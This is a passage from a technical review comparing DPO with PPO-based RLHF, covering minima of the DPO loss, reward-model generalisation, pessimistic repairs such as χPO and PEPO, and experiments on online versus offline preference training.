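log( 1 + (b/a)^β ).

The DPO loss reaches its minimum, zero, whenever b = 0 and a is positive. The model (1, 0, 0) minimises it, but so does (0.1, 0, 0.9), which gives the third answer 90% of the time even though that answer appears in no comparison. PPO can't produce the second model, because the RLHF optimum multiplies each reference probability by a positive number, and the third answer's reference probability is zero.

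From this example they conclude that the solutions PPO can find are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. The first part of the theorem, that every PPO solution also minimises the DPO loss, follows from the 2023 derivation. DPO can therefore exploit the same flaws in the preference data that PPO could exploit through a reward model. The second part, that DPO has additional solutions, depends entirely on the zero in the example.

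A language model's final layer gives every token a probability above zero, so the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability. The derivation of DPO also requires this, because the implicit reward of the third answer would otherwise involve a division by zero. If we change the reference model to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and keep the same pair, we get the table below. All three models minimise the DPO loss. The last column shows how far above the first answer a reward model would have to score the third for RLHF to produce the same model at β = 0.1.

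| Model | KL divergence from the reference | Third answer's reward minus the first's |
|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0, 0.10) | 0.66 | −0.15 |
| (0.67, 0, 0.33) | 0.51 | 0 |
| (0.10, 0, 0.90) | 1.22 | 0.29 |

Each of these rewards fits the single pair perfectly, because the pair contains no information about the third answer. RLHF can therefore reach all three models. The same is true of any model that gives every answer a positive probability, because its implicit reward is a valid reward function and the model is the RLHF optimum for that reward. If the reference model also gives every answer a positive probability, the inclusion is strict only because of solutions with probabilities of exactly zero, which a real network never reaches.

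A very small reference probability isn't much protection either. If the third answer starts at one in a billion and the other two share the rest equally, it needs a reward only 2.2 higher than the first answer's to reach 90% probability at β = 0.1, or 22 higher at β = 1. A KL penalty discourages answers the reference model rarely gives, but a large enough error in the reward model can still outweigh it.

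### What then separates DPO from PPO

The two methods can still reach different solutions. In RLHF, the third answer's reward depends on how the reward model generalises from the pair, while in DPO it depends on how training changes the language model's probability for that answer. If each answer had a separate score, training from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) would approach (1, 0, 0), but because a language model uses the same weights for all answers, training can lead to a different distribution.

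PPO also generates answers during training. Suppose the model has drifted to (0.10, 0, 0.90), and the reward model scores the first and third answers equally. PPO will sample the third answer often and incur the KL penalty each time. Moving to (0.67, 0, 0.33) would raise the RLHF objective by 0.07 at β = 0.1, so PPO will tend to move the model back. The DPO loss is already at its minimum at (0.10, 0, 0.90) and has no gradient there. If the reward model instead overrates the third answer by 0.29, PPO will also keep the model at (0.10, 0, 0.90).

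Xu and colleagues tested this in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers to each, using a simple neural network as the model and another as the reward model. The preference pairs covered only some of the answers. DPO raised the probability of one unseen answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some unseen answers too highly, but PPO kept their probabilities low and learned the best answer to each prompt. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty on generated answers. The unseen answers here had some probability under the reference model, so the result is better evidence about real models than the theorem is. It is evidence about which minimum of the loss training reaches, but only in one very small setting.

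### Many answers and few pairs

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) make the same point for datasets of any size. They write each pair as a row with one entry for every possible answer to every prompt. The entry is 1 for the chosen answer, −1 for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a row by the list of log ratios, log(π / π_ref), gives that pair's margin before scaling by β. The loss depends on the model only through these products, so any change to the log ratios that preserves all the products leaves the loss unchanged.

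Such changes exist whenever the matrix has fewer rows than columns. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible answers of just ten tokens, while the Reddit dataset has 92,000 pairs, so the matrix is rank-deficient.

They prove that the loss has infinitely many minima that give weight to unseen answers, under two conditions. Each prompt must have at least one answer missing from the data, and it must be possible to change the probabilities of the answers in the data without changing any margin. The proof applies such a change so that at least one of those answers becomes less likely, then adjusts the unseen answer so that the probabilities again add up to one. As an example, they take a dataset in which one person prefers the first answer to the second and another prefers the reverse. The loss is lowest when the two answers are equally likely, so (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0,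 0, 1) both minimise it.

A single preference pair is enough to satisfy the second condition, although Rafailov and colleagues call it the harder one and suggest that conflicting preferences can satisfy it. Adding the same amount to the log ratios of the chosen and rejected answers never changes their margin. This amount plays the same role as β log Z(x), which cancels in the derivation of DPO. Conflicting preferences matter instead because they make the best margin finite, so the loss has an exact minimum.

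If the pairs linked every possible answer to every other, the requirement that probabilities add up to one would determine the missing amount. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses a similar condition to show that IPO is equivalent to a convex optimisation problem when the reference model and the process that generates the pairs both give every answer a positive probability. A fixed dataset with one pair per prompt is very far from this, since it links only two of the possible answers to each prompt.

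Rafailov and colleagues tested where training goes when the loss permits so much, using a small tree in which a model chooses one of three branches at each step, much as a language model chooses tokens. They trained a recurrent neural network to imitate three paths, then gave it one preference between two of them. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, a large share of the probability moved to paths outside the data, mostly to a few of them, and the trends were similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. IPO's fixed margin didn't prevent this shift. DPO kept much of the probability on the chosen path in one run, and three more runs with the same settings varied considerably, so chance differences between runs can determine which solution DPO finds.

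A single preference pair is a deliberately extreme case, and all of these examples also differ from a language model in how much probability the compared answers start with. In the three-answer case, the two compared answers start with most or all of it. A real solution of 200 tokens, with an average probability of about 0.7 per token, has a probability of around 10⁻³¹, so nearly everything a language model writes, before or after training, is missing from its preference pairs. Many of the missing answers to a mathematics problem are right, and it matters which of them gain probability. The loss doesn't determine this, so it depends on how the network generalises.

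### Penalties for answers the data don't cover

One family of repairs, known as pessimism, treats answers with little data behind them as if they were bad. Its theory measures coverage with the concentrability coefficient, which is the average ratio of model probability to data probability, the same quantity that the strict coverage premise limits. A model that always gives the same answer has a coefficient of 2 if that answer makes up half the data, and 1,000 if it appears once in a thousand samples. Guarantees for DPO depend on the highest coefficient of any model that training could produce. A pessimistic method needs a low coefficient only for a good model, and is then guaranteed to do nearly as well as that model.

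Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024, gets such a guarantee from a small change to the loss. DPO's implicit reward is β log z, where z = π / π_ref, and χPO replaces it with β(z + log z). Suppose the chosen answer is twice as likely as under the reference and the rejected one is half as likely. The margin is 1.39β in DPO and 2.89β in χPO. If both answers then become ten times less likely, the DPO margin stays the same, while the χPO margin drops to 1.54β and the loss rises. χPO therefore discourages shifting probability from the pair to other answers. This protection weakens as the pair's probabilities fall, because z approaches zero and the χPO reward becomes nearly the same as DPO's.

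χPO avoided a decline in Nguyen and colleagues' runs on summaries, but those used only a 3B model. Its guarantee also assumes that the reference model generated the training answers, as Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out. Solutions that a model has sampled for its own training come close to meeting this condition. UltraFeedback doesn't, because its answers come from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't compute.

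Barla and colleagues avoid the assumption by training several models. Their method, PEPO, splits the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains a small add-on to the same language model on each, using a slightly modified DPO loss. It then gives each answer the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it, and rescales these values to add up to one. Suppose one model splits its probability equally between a good answer and an unseen answer C, and another splits it equally between the good answer and an unseen answer D. The lowest values are 0.5 for the good answer and zero for C and D, so after rescaling, the combined model always gives the good answer.

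Nobody can compute the lowest probability for every possible text, so PEPO samples an answer from one of the models and accepts or rejects it according to the others. In this example it would reject half of its samples, and it rejects more when the models disagree more. The paper also offers a faster approximation that combines the models token by token. Before comparing models, the exact version takes each model's average log ratio on answers to the same prompt in the other subsets, and subtracts it from that model's log ratio. This removes the amount that preference pairs leave undetermined, but it requires several pairs per prompt.

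Of these repairs, PEPO has the largest reported tests. Barla and colleagues report that it consistently improved on DPO with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and also did well with Yi-34B. The proof covers only the case where prompts and answers form a finite table and the models learn from separate data. In a language model, all the add-ons start from the same network and could overrate the same unfamiliar answer, and taking the lowest of their probabilities would not then correct the error. The proof also assumes Bradley-Terry preferences with bounded rewards, so it doesn't extend to labels under which a right solution always wins.

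Im and colleagues address the undetermined amount more directly, with methods they call N-DPO and N-SimPO. Their penalty is

λ · ( log( (p(chosen) + p(rejected)) / (p_ref(chosen) + p_ref(rejected)) ) )²,

where p is the average probability per token (a geometric mean) and λ sets the strength. Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the only pair prefers B to A. Training could end at (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), where most of the probability has gone to C. The penalty there is 0.72λ. At (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) it is zero, since A and B still have 0.7 between them, and the model has learned the preference at least as well.

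For long answers, the penalty works less directly, because it preserves an average per token and the two solutions hold almost none of the total probability. It can still stop the tokens in a pair from becoming much less likely. Im and colleagues found that a few tokens account for much of the fall in likelihood under DPO. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the log ratio of most tokens stayed between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each answer was typically around −10. The penalty mainly affected these extreme tokens and kept the chosen answers at about their original likelihood during training on UltraFeedback. Im and colleagues published gains on chat and general benchmarks in July 2026 and explained them this way, but they gave no guarantee like PEPO's.

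Oh and colleagues tested a more modest repair on mathematics. They estimate where the model is heading by extending the change in its token scores since the reference model, usually by half as much again, and calculate each pair's weight from this estimate. The weight therefore fades when the model has moved less far from the reference. With DPO, this added between 0.4 and 1.8 points across the three models and two benchmarks. It slows the approach to an infinite margin but doesn't change the minima of the loss.

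They also tried a KL penalty that doesn't require generating new answers, on Qwen 3 4B with the loss that doesn't use Bradley-Terry. Unlike PPO's penalty, theirs used the reference model's answers, which were already in the dataset, and penalised the trained model for making them less likely. The average over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 48.4%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86.8% to 76.6%. Applying PPO's version to DPO would mean sampling from the model throughout training, which would remove much of the compute saving that makes offline training attractive.

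## How well the implicit reward judges answers, and what a separate reward model adds

Preference pairs cover almost none of the answers a model could give, so DPO's effect on the rest depends on how its implicit reward generalises. If training lowers the implicit reward of a correct solution that is missing from the data, the model becomes less likely to write that solution. An explicit reward model is trained on the same pairs, so it helps only if it generalises better.

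### Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs

Researchers usually measure a reward by its accuracy, the share of new preference pairs in which it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Guessing gives 50%. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on the same pairs, once with DPO and once as explicit reward models. It tests both versions on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on pairs from five other datasets. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three models.

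| Training pairs | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |

On the training dataset, the implicit and explicit rewards were about equal, with the explicit reward ahead in 52% of comparisons. On the other datasets, the explicit reward was ahead in over 90% of comparisons, but its advantage of about three points was small compared with the drop in accuracy for both, which was about 13 points for the implicit reward and 10 for the explicit one. Some of that drop may come from the labels, since people chose the better answers in some of these datasets and GPT-4 chose them in others.

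Lin and colleagues also changed the prompts and the answers separately, using Gemma 2B. In one test, they trained rewards on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. In the other, they trained rewards on UltraFeedback and tested them on answers that Llama 3 8B had written to UltraFeedback prompts. The explicit reward did better than the implicit one in both.

None of the training data was specifically about reasoning, but RewardBench, a collection of test pairs for reward models, has a reasoning section. On that section, Gemma 2B trained on UltraFeedback scored 83.0% as an explicit reward model and 71.7% as an implicit one. After training on HH-RLHF, the scores were 70.3% and 65.0%. After training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit version did better, scoring 73.6% against 62.0% for the explicit one. The explicit reward's advantage on reasoning therefore depends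 on the training pairs, at least for a model this small.

A few points of accuracy can matter when a reward is used to label new data. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO with Gemma 2B, in which the model wrote eight answers to each prompt. They picked the best and worst answers using either an explicit or an implicit reward, both trained on the same preference pairs. After ordinary DPO, the model won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length. The two further rounds raised this to 13.9% with the explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

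### Judging an answer by its wording

The implicit reward and an explicit reward model differ even though they can start from the same network and train on the same pairs with the same loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to the last step of the calculation. An explicit reward model computes its score by applying one linear layer to the network's vector for the whole answer, and such vectors largely reflect meaning. The implicit reward adds up the log probabilities of the particular tokens in the answer.

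The effect is easiest to see with one-token answers, when training changes only the network's last layer. In a language model, that layer holds a separate vector for each token. Training the model to prefer "Yes" to "No" changes only the vectors for those two tokens, so the implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Never" stay equal throughout training. An explicit reward model has a single vector in its last layer, which moves towards the representation of "Yes" and away from that of "No". If the network represents "Sure" much as it represents "Yes", the reward for "Sure" rises too. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting the implicit reward's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%, while the explicit reward can rank them correctly.

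When training changes every layer, the implicit reward can do worse than guessing. Razin and colleagues trained four small models on prompts that asked whether they agreed with a statement, using four ways of agreeing as chosen answers and four ways of disagreeing as rejected ones. Both the implicit and explicit rewards always preferred agreement in these wordings, even on new prompts. When the answers were paraphrased, the explicit reward still preferred agreement every time, but the implicit reward did so only 2% of the time.

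Their analysis of a single update suggests why. Raising the probability of one token tends to lower the implicit reward of other tokens that could have appeared in its place, including its synonyms. Likelihood displacement seems related, as when training a model to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" moved probability to "No" and "Never".

Results on ordinary preference data were less extreme. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. The explicit reward usually did better on the test answers, both in their original form and after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased them or translated them into French or Spanish. The implicit reward did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were different subjects from the training data. When the researchers instead trained the models on pairs of right and wrong mathematical solutions, both rewards were nearly perfect on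 held-out pairs from the same collection, but the explicit reward did better on a different set of mathematics pairs.

Unfamiliar wording therefore seems to harm the implicit reward more than an unfamiliar subject does. This is a concern for reasoning because a model can express the same correct argument in many ways, and a dataset contains only a few of them.

### Good classifiers that write poor answers

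Rafailov and colleagues compared the implicit reward's accuracy with GPT-4-judged win rates in the summarisation runs that showed over-optimisation. They found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Among models of the same size, accuracy did not predict win rate. This suggests that developers cannot use accuracy in place of sampling answers when choosing between DPO runs.

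Accuracy, like the DPO loss, does not measure how much probability a model gives to answers outside the pair. Suppose one model gives a right answer 75% of the time, a wrong one 15% and nonsense 10%, while another, trained from the same reference model, gives them 5%, 1% and 94% of the time. Their accuracy on the pair is the same, but the first model is right 15 times as often.

A model's implicit reward can rank every right answer above every wrong one even if the model almost never solves the problem. To create a reward margin of δ, training only has to multiply the odds of a right answer by exp(δ/β), which is about 22,000 when δ = 1 and β = 0.1. If the reference model solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, the trained model could reach this margin and solve it only about twice in 100 million attempts.

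Razin and colleagues found such a case with Pythia 1B. The prompts described networks of points, and the chosen answers were routes that visited every point once and returned to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. On new networks, the implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward 98.0%, but the language model behind the implicit reward never wrote a valid route itself.

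The result counts against a common explanation of the implicit reward's weakness, that it judges answers badly because the same model also has to learn to generate them. But it isn't evidence that RLHF would have produced a model that writes better answers. The RLHF optimum for a reward difference of δ also multiplies the starting model's odds by exp(δ/β), so a starting model that almost never succeeds needs a smaller β or a larger reward difference under either method.

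### Ranking by probability alone

The implicit reward compares an answer's probability under the trained model with its probability under the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) instead measures how often a trained model ranks the preferred answer above the other, and finds that existing models fall far short of the accuracy they could reach under ideal conditions. DPO rarely corrected pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly.

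The DPO loss explains this, because a pair loses its influence on training as its margin grows. If the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability 46 lower than the rejected one, then at β = 0.1 the pair has hardly any influence left by the time training has closed that gap. But the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly as soon as the gap has narrowed at all.

A gap that large is not unusual. With an average probability of 0.7 per token, a chosen answer 129 tokens longer than the rejected one would start with a log-probability 46 lower from length alone. Ranking by total probability therefore partly measures length, and a good long solution may never become more likely than a short wrong one. The ranking paper itself does not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality.

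Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, treat the same fact as a flaw in the equivalence proof. They argue that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if the RLHF optimum gives every chosen answer a higher probability than its rejected partner. This requires

log π_ref(chosen | x) − log π_ref(rejected | x) > −(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) / β.

When a pair violates this condition, they say, DPO can reduce its loss while the model still prefers the rejected answer.

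Suppose the true rewards of a chosen and a rejected answer differ by 1, β = 0.1, and the reference model's log-probability for the chosen answer is 12 lower than for the rejected one. At the RLHF optimum, the reward difference narrows this gap by 10, so the chosen answer's log-probability is still 2 lower and the model writes the rejected answer about seven times as often. DPO has the same optimum here. If people choose the better answer 73% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model implies for a reward difference of 1, the DPO loss is also lowest when the gap has narrowed from 12 to 2. The derivation of DPO uses only the change in the gap, so it doesn't depend on which answer ends up more probable.

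Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would also prefer the rejected answer in such a case, but they regard this as a correct balance between reward and KL penalty. Their condition is better understood as a limit on both methods than as a difference between them. A strong penalty can preserve a reference model's bad preferences, which matters when that model is poor.

Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation, adds a margin to the DPO loss so that a pair keeps its influence for longer. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, it won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, compared with 28.9% for DPO, and the 90% confidence intervals don't overlap. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were closer, at 26.6% and 25.1%. These gains suggest that the extra margin can help in conversation, whether or not the theorem behind it is right.

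### When the network can't express the optimum

The equivalence proof also assumes that the language model can express the optimum. That assumption is especially doubtful when developers train only some of the model's weights. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out which method does better when it fails, or when the reward model can't express the true reward. They assumed unlimited preference data and perfect training, and measured each result by the average true reward minus the KL penalty.

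| Reward model can express the true reward | Language model can express the optimum | Which method does better |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither, because both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Neither if both can express the same rewards, and otherwise either |

In the second row, RLHF learns the right reward and then searches for the best language model in its policy class. DPO searches for the language model whose implicit reward best predicts the preferences, which may not be the same one. Shi and colleagues show that new samples don't always fix this, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring online DPO close to RLHF. In the third row, RLHF optimises for a poor reward model, a problem DPO avoids because it doesn't use one. In the last row, online DPO can beat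 both offline DPO and RLHF if the reward model and the language model can express the same rewards.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes the problem as one of estimation. DPO selects the reward, among those the language model can express, whose predicted preferences are closest to the true preferences in KL divergence. Each pair of answers is weighted by how often it occurs in the data. If the model can express the true reward, these weights don't matter once there is enough data. If it can't, no available reward fits every comparison, and the errors DPO makes depend on which comparisons are more frequent.

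In one example, a prompt has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The language model has a single adjustable weight, and whatever its value, C's implicit reward exceeds B's by exactly as much as B's exceeds A's. The best choice is to leave the model unchanged, since changing the weight in either direction makes B less likely. An explicit reward model with a separate score for each answer would learn the rewards exactly, and RLHF would then leave the language model unchanged.

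DPO's result depends on how often each pair of answers is compared. If 80% of comparisons are between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 10% between A and C, then at β = 1 DPO gives A, B and C probabilities of 18%, 31% and 51%. Most of the data favours B over A, and the only way to raise B above A also raises C. The average true reward falls from 0.33 to 0.31, even though the data is unlimited and covers every pair. If the three comparisons had been equally common, DPO would also have made no change.

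A large network has billions of weights instead of one, so an error this crude is unlikely. Shi and colleagues still expect the second row of their table to describe language models better than the third. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, whereas the optimal language model has to adjust each token's probability according to how good the answers that continue from it would be. That depends on both the reward and what the reference model tends to write next. This function is more complicated, so a network of a given size is more likely to approximate it poorly.

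Their experiments used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and treated the scores of a published harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the language model's layers but gave RLHF the true reward, RLHF did better than online DPO. When they trained the whole language model but used a weak reward model, online DPO did better. Both results agree with the theory, but the language model was small and old.

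They also apply the theory to earlier comparisons, with mixed success. PPO's lead on Code Llama fits the second row, because test cases gave PPO an exact reward, but PPO also had more training and DPO was trained on mismatched pairs. They attribute DPO's 2023 win over PPO on film-review sentiment to a weak reward model. That can't be the whole explanation, since DPO also beat a version of PPO trained on the true reward.

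### Whether a judge needs fewer examples

A more complicated target can also take more examples to learn. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which a model writes two tokens. The first token has d features, but only k of them affect its reward. A reward model trained to use as few features as possible can find those k, and its error is at most of the order of √(k log d / n), where n is the number of preference pairs. DPO must also learn how the first token affects what comes next, which can involve all d features, and its error is at least of the order of d/n.

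If 10 out of 10,000 features matter, then with 10,000 pairs these formulas give about 0.1 for the reward model and 1 for DPO. The DPO value shrinks faster as data accumulate, so the two are equal at about a million pairs, and beyond that the theorem no longer guarantees that the reward model has the smaller error. The formulas leave out constant factors, so this crossing point is only a rough guide. The proof also fixes the weights for the second token at their correct values, and the reward model needs a penalty on the number of features, which the usual training loss doesn't include.

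In a test with 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons, Shi and colleagues found that explicit reward models built on GPT-2 Large made better use of small datasets than DPO. Their theoretical construction shows that two-stage training can need fewer examples, but it doesn't show how often real preferences have the structure it assumes.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument, starting from the puzzle that training on new answers sampled from the language model usually works better than training it directly on preference pairs. The new answers add no information about people's preferences, and a reward model trained on the pairs can't contain more of that information than the pairs do. If the reward model and the language model can express the same rewards, including the best fit to the data, RLHF and DPO even give the same result.

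To study this, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss throughout. Their reward model started from the same SFT model as offline DPO and learned from the same pairs. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model picked the best and worst, and the researchers ran DPO on these new pairs. They call this online DPO, but the runs below use one round of iterative DPO. GPT-4o compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones.

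| Training | Win rate, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| DPO on new samples from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on new samples from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

At 1.4B parameters, training on new summaries sampled from the SFT model scored 6.4 points higher than offline DPO with the same number of updates, and no person had judged the new summaries. A second pass over the original pairs added only 2.5 points.

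Their explanation is that judging is often simpler than generating, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than completing one. A network can then learn the judge from fewer preference pairs than it would need to learn the generator. Reinforcement learning or online DPO uses the judge to train a language model, which limits the search to models that are optimal for some simple judge, whereas offline DPO searches among all the language models the network can express.

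Suppose a network can express a billion different language models, and only a thousand of them are optimal for a simple reward. Singling out one model takes about 30 yes-or-no facts if it could be any of the billion, but only about ten if it must be among the thousand. Each preference label supplies at most one such fact. The smaller search is useful only if people's preferences follow a simple reward, since otherwise the best model would not be among the thousand.

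The reward model in these experiments was as large as the language model, so it could express just as many functions. The argument therefore depends on neural networks needing fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they are large enough to learn complicated ones. Much research supports this, but researchers still disagree about the cause.

### Testing the explanation

Swamy and colleagues first tested whether judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A 6.9B language model wrote up to 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model chose the best. A 1.4B reward model chose about as well as a 6.9B one. When a 1.4B language model wrote the summaries, using a larger reward model brought no clear improvement, but replacing the language model with a larger one did.

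The evidence from summaries may not carry over to mathematics. In Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs, a larger reward model improved the results on GSM8K but hardly helped on other tasks. Judging a mathematical solution seems to need a larger network than judging a summary, at least when the judge can't run a program to check the solution. This doesn't mean that judging a solution is harder than producing one.

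If this explanation is right, new samples should also stop helping when judging is no simpler than generating. Swamy and colleagues created two such cases with the 1.4B model. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, which require little planning. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a round of new samples raised this to only 23.2%. On full summaries, the same step had raised the win rate from 49.7% to 59.3%.

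In the second case, they made judging harder by scoring each summary with ROUGE-L, which measures how many of its words appear, in the same order, in a summary written by a person. The reward model was not given that summary, so to judge perfectly it would have had to have learned the text already, and a model that had learned the text could write it out. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and a round of new samples gave 0.352. A second pass over the original pairs gave 0.358, so the offline model still had room to improve.

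Both predictions came true, but other explanations would also fit the results. There are far fewer possible two-word answers than possible full summaries, so preference pairs cover more of them and the model has less room to drift towards unseen answers. A reward model that can't see the text it is supposed to compare with will label new samples badly, and bad labels would remove the benefit of new samples under almost any theory.

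Swamy and colleagues also report experimental evidence against five alternative hypotheses, including that online training keeps the model closer to the reference model, that online training is easier to optimise, and that a reward model can learn from more varied data. They say their own hypothesis has the least evidence against it, but accept that the others may contribute.

The route-finding experiment by Razin and colleagues conflicts with Swamy and colleagues' claim that an implicit reward is harder to learn because it has to represent something as complex as a generator. The Pythia model could not write a valid route, but it learned to recognise valid routes slightly better than an explicit reward model did. The two groups agree that explicit rewards usually generalise better from the same preference pairs, but Razin and colleagues attribute this to the implicit reward's dependence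 on particular tokens. If they are right, a separate reward model would help even on tasks where judging is no simpler than generating.

### When a program is the judge

With a verifiable reward, developers don't have to learn a judge. Swamy and colleagues suggest that arguments like theirs also apply to reinforcement learning with such rewards. One part does apply, since the checker is a simple judge and training against it favours models that do well by its standard. But because the judge isn't learned, there is no saving in the number of examples needed to learn it. The puzzle that motivated their hypothesis also disappears, because a checker provides new information when it scores a new solution, whereas a reward model can only extrapolate from the old pairs.

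GRPO can learn from many more verdicts than offline DPO. If offline DPO uses four checked solutions to each of 7,500 problems, it learns from 30,000 verdicts. A single pass of GRPO over the same problems, with 64 solutions to each, uses 480,000. GRPO could therefore outperform offline DPO even if judging mathematics were exactly as hard as solving it. To measure what a learned judge contributes, researchers could train a reward model on the 30,000 verdicts and use it to label the new solutions. Any gain over offline DPO would then come from learning a judge first, and any further gain from replacing that judge with the checker would come from the extra verdicts.

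Shi and colleagues classify a checker as a reward model that represents the true reward exactly, if the developer wants only a correct final answer. With unlimited data and perfect training, reinforcement learning should then never do worse than offline DPO. Real training is imperfect, and in Li's runs a 0.5B model scored slightly higher after offline DPO than after GRPO.

A checker also limits the damage from the implicit reward's sensitivity to wording. Suppose training on one correct solution makes another correct solution, worded differently, less likely. Offline DPO gets no signal of this, because the second solution isn't in its data. In online training, the checker marks the second solution as correct whenever the model writes it, and the next update can raise its probability again. This works only while the solution is still likely enough to appear among the samples.

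## Whether fresh samples close the gap

Online training lets a judge correct mistakes that would not show up in a fixed set of answers. To measure how much this helps, researchers must change only where the answers come from and keep the loss and starting model the same. If online DPO then does as well as PPO or GRPO, the DPO loss does not explain why offline DPO does worse. If online DPO still falls short, the loss is probably part of the problem.

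In theory, the source of the answers need not matter. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that the DPO loss has exactly one optimum when the pairs can include every answer. If preferences also follow the Bradley-Terry model, that optimum is the same however the pairs were generated. Any benefit from fresh samples must therefore come from some way in which real training differs from the theory's assumptions, such as limited data or a network that can't express the optimum.

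### One loss with old and new answers

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran this comparison on four datasets: one of summaries, two of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and one of chatbot comparisons from Chatbot Arena. None of these tasks has answers that a program can check. PPO is hard to run on fixed answers, so they used the IPO loss, which works with either fixed answers or fresh samples. They expect DPO to behave similarly.

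A preference model with 11 billion parameters acted as the gold judge and relabelled all the pairs. Offline runs trained directly on these pairs. Online runs first used them to train a proxy judge with 770 million parameters, the same size as the language model. The language model then wrote two new answers to each prompt, and the proxy chose the better one. Online training therefore had no extra information about the gold judge's preferences.

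Online and offline training both over-optimised, but online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets. The margin was wider on summaries and helpfulness than on the other two. Tuning doesn't explain the higher peaks, because Tang and colleagues used one group of settings for online training but kept the best results from several for offline training.

They then tested five explanations. One was that online training does better because it covers a wider variety of answers. To test this, they saved all the pairs from an online run, with the proxy's labels, and used them as an offline dataset. In their original order, these pairs reproduce the online run. When they shuffled the pairs, training covered exactly the same answers but did little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. Performance dropped only when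 the order was heavily disturbed. The answers therefore seem to help most when they resemble what the model would write at that point in training, but the match doesn't have to be exact.

A second explanation was that the original answers were too poor. To test it, the team generated pairs from the final online model, which wrote much better answers, and had the gold judge label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved the SFT model. Pairs that combined an answer from the SFT model with one from an early stage of online training worked much better than pairs taken from the early and final stages. Having at least one answer from the model about to be trained mattered more than a larger difference in quality between the two answers, which didn't help by itself.

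The source of the samples may reconcile the shuffling result with that of Swamy and colleagues, who improved a model with a single round of new samples labelled by a reward model. They sampled from the model they were about to train, or from the SFT model it was trained from. Most of the shuffled pairs came from later versions of the model, whose answers the SFT model would rarely write.

Tang and colleagues also asked whether online training did better because the proxy was a better classifier than the language model. The proxy, which had the advantage of seeing both answers at once, classified 70–90% of its training pairs correctly, while the offline models peaked at about 70%. But among offline models, those that classified more accurately did not write better answers. The online models wrote the best answers but ranked fewer than half of the original pairs correctly. The offline loss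 trained models to classify a fixed set of pairs, which improved their writing only indirectly.

Next, they replaced IPO with a loss that only imitates the chosen answer in each pair. Online training still did better on most datasets, so the contrast between chosen and rejected answers can't fully explain the gap. With this loss, however, shuffled online pairs worked as well as online training. One possible reason, which nobody has tested on these runs, is that imitation never lowers the probability of a rejected answer. Contrastive training on shuffled pairs often lowers the probability of answers that the model is already unlikely to write, which can trigger the squeezing effect.

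The last explanation for the gap was that the models were too small. Increasing the language model from 770 million to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly. The increase helped training on shuffled online pairs more, at least on two of the three datasets tested. Coverage may therefore explain more of the gap for larger models than for small ones.

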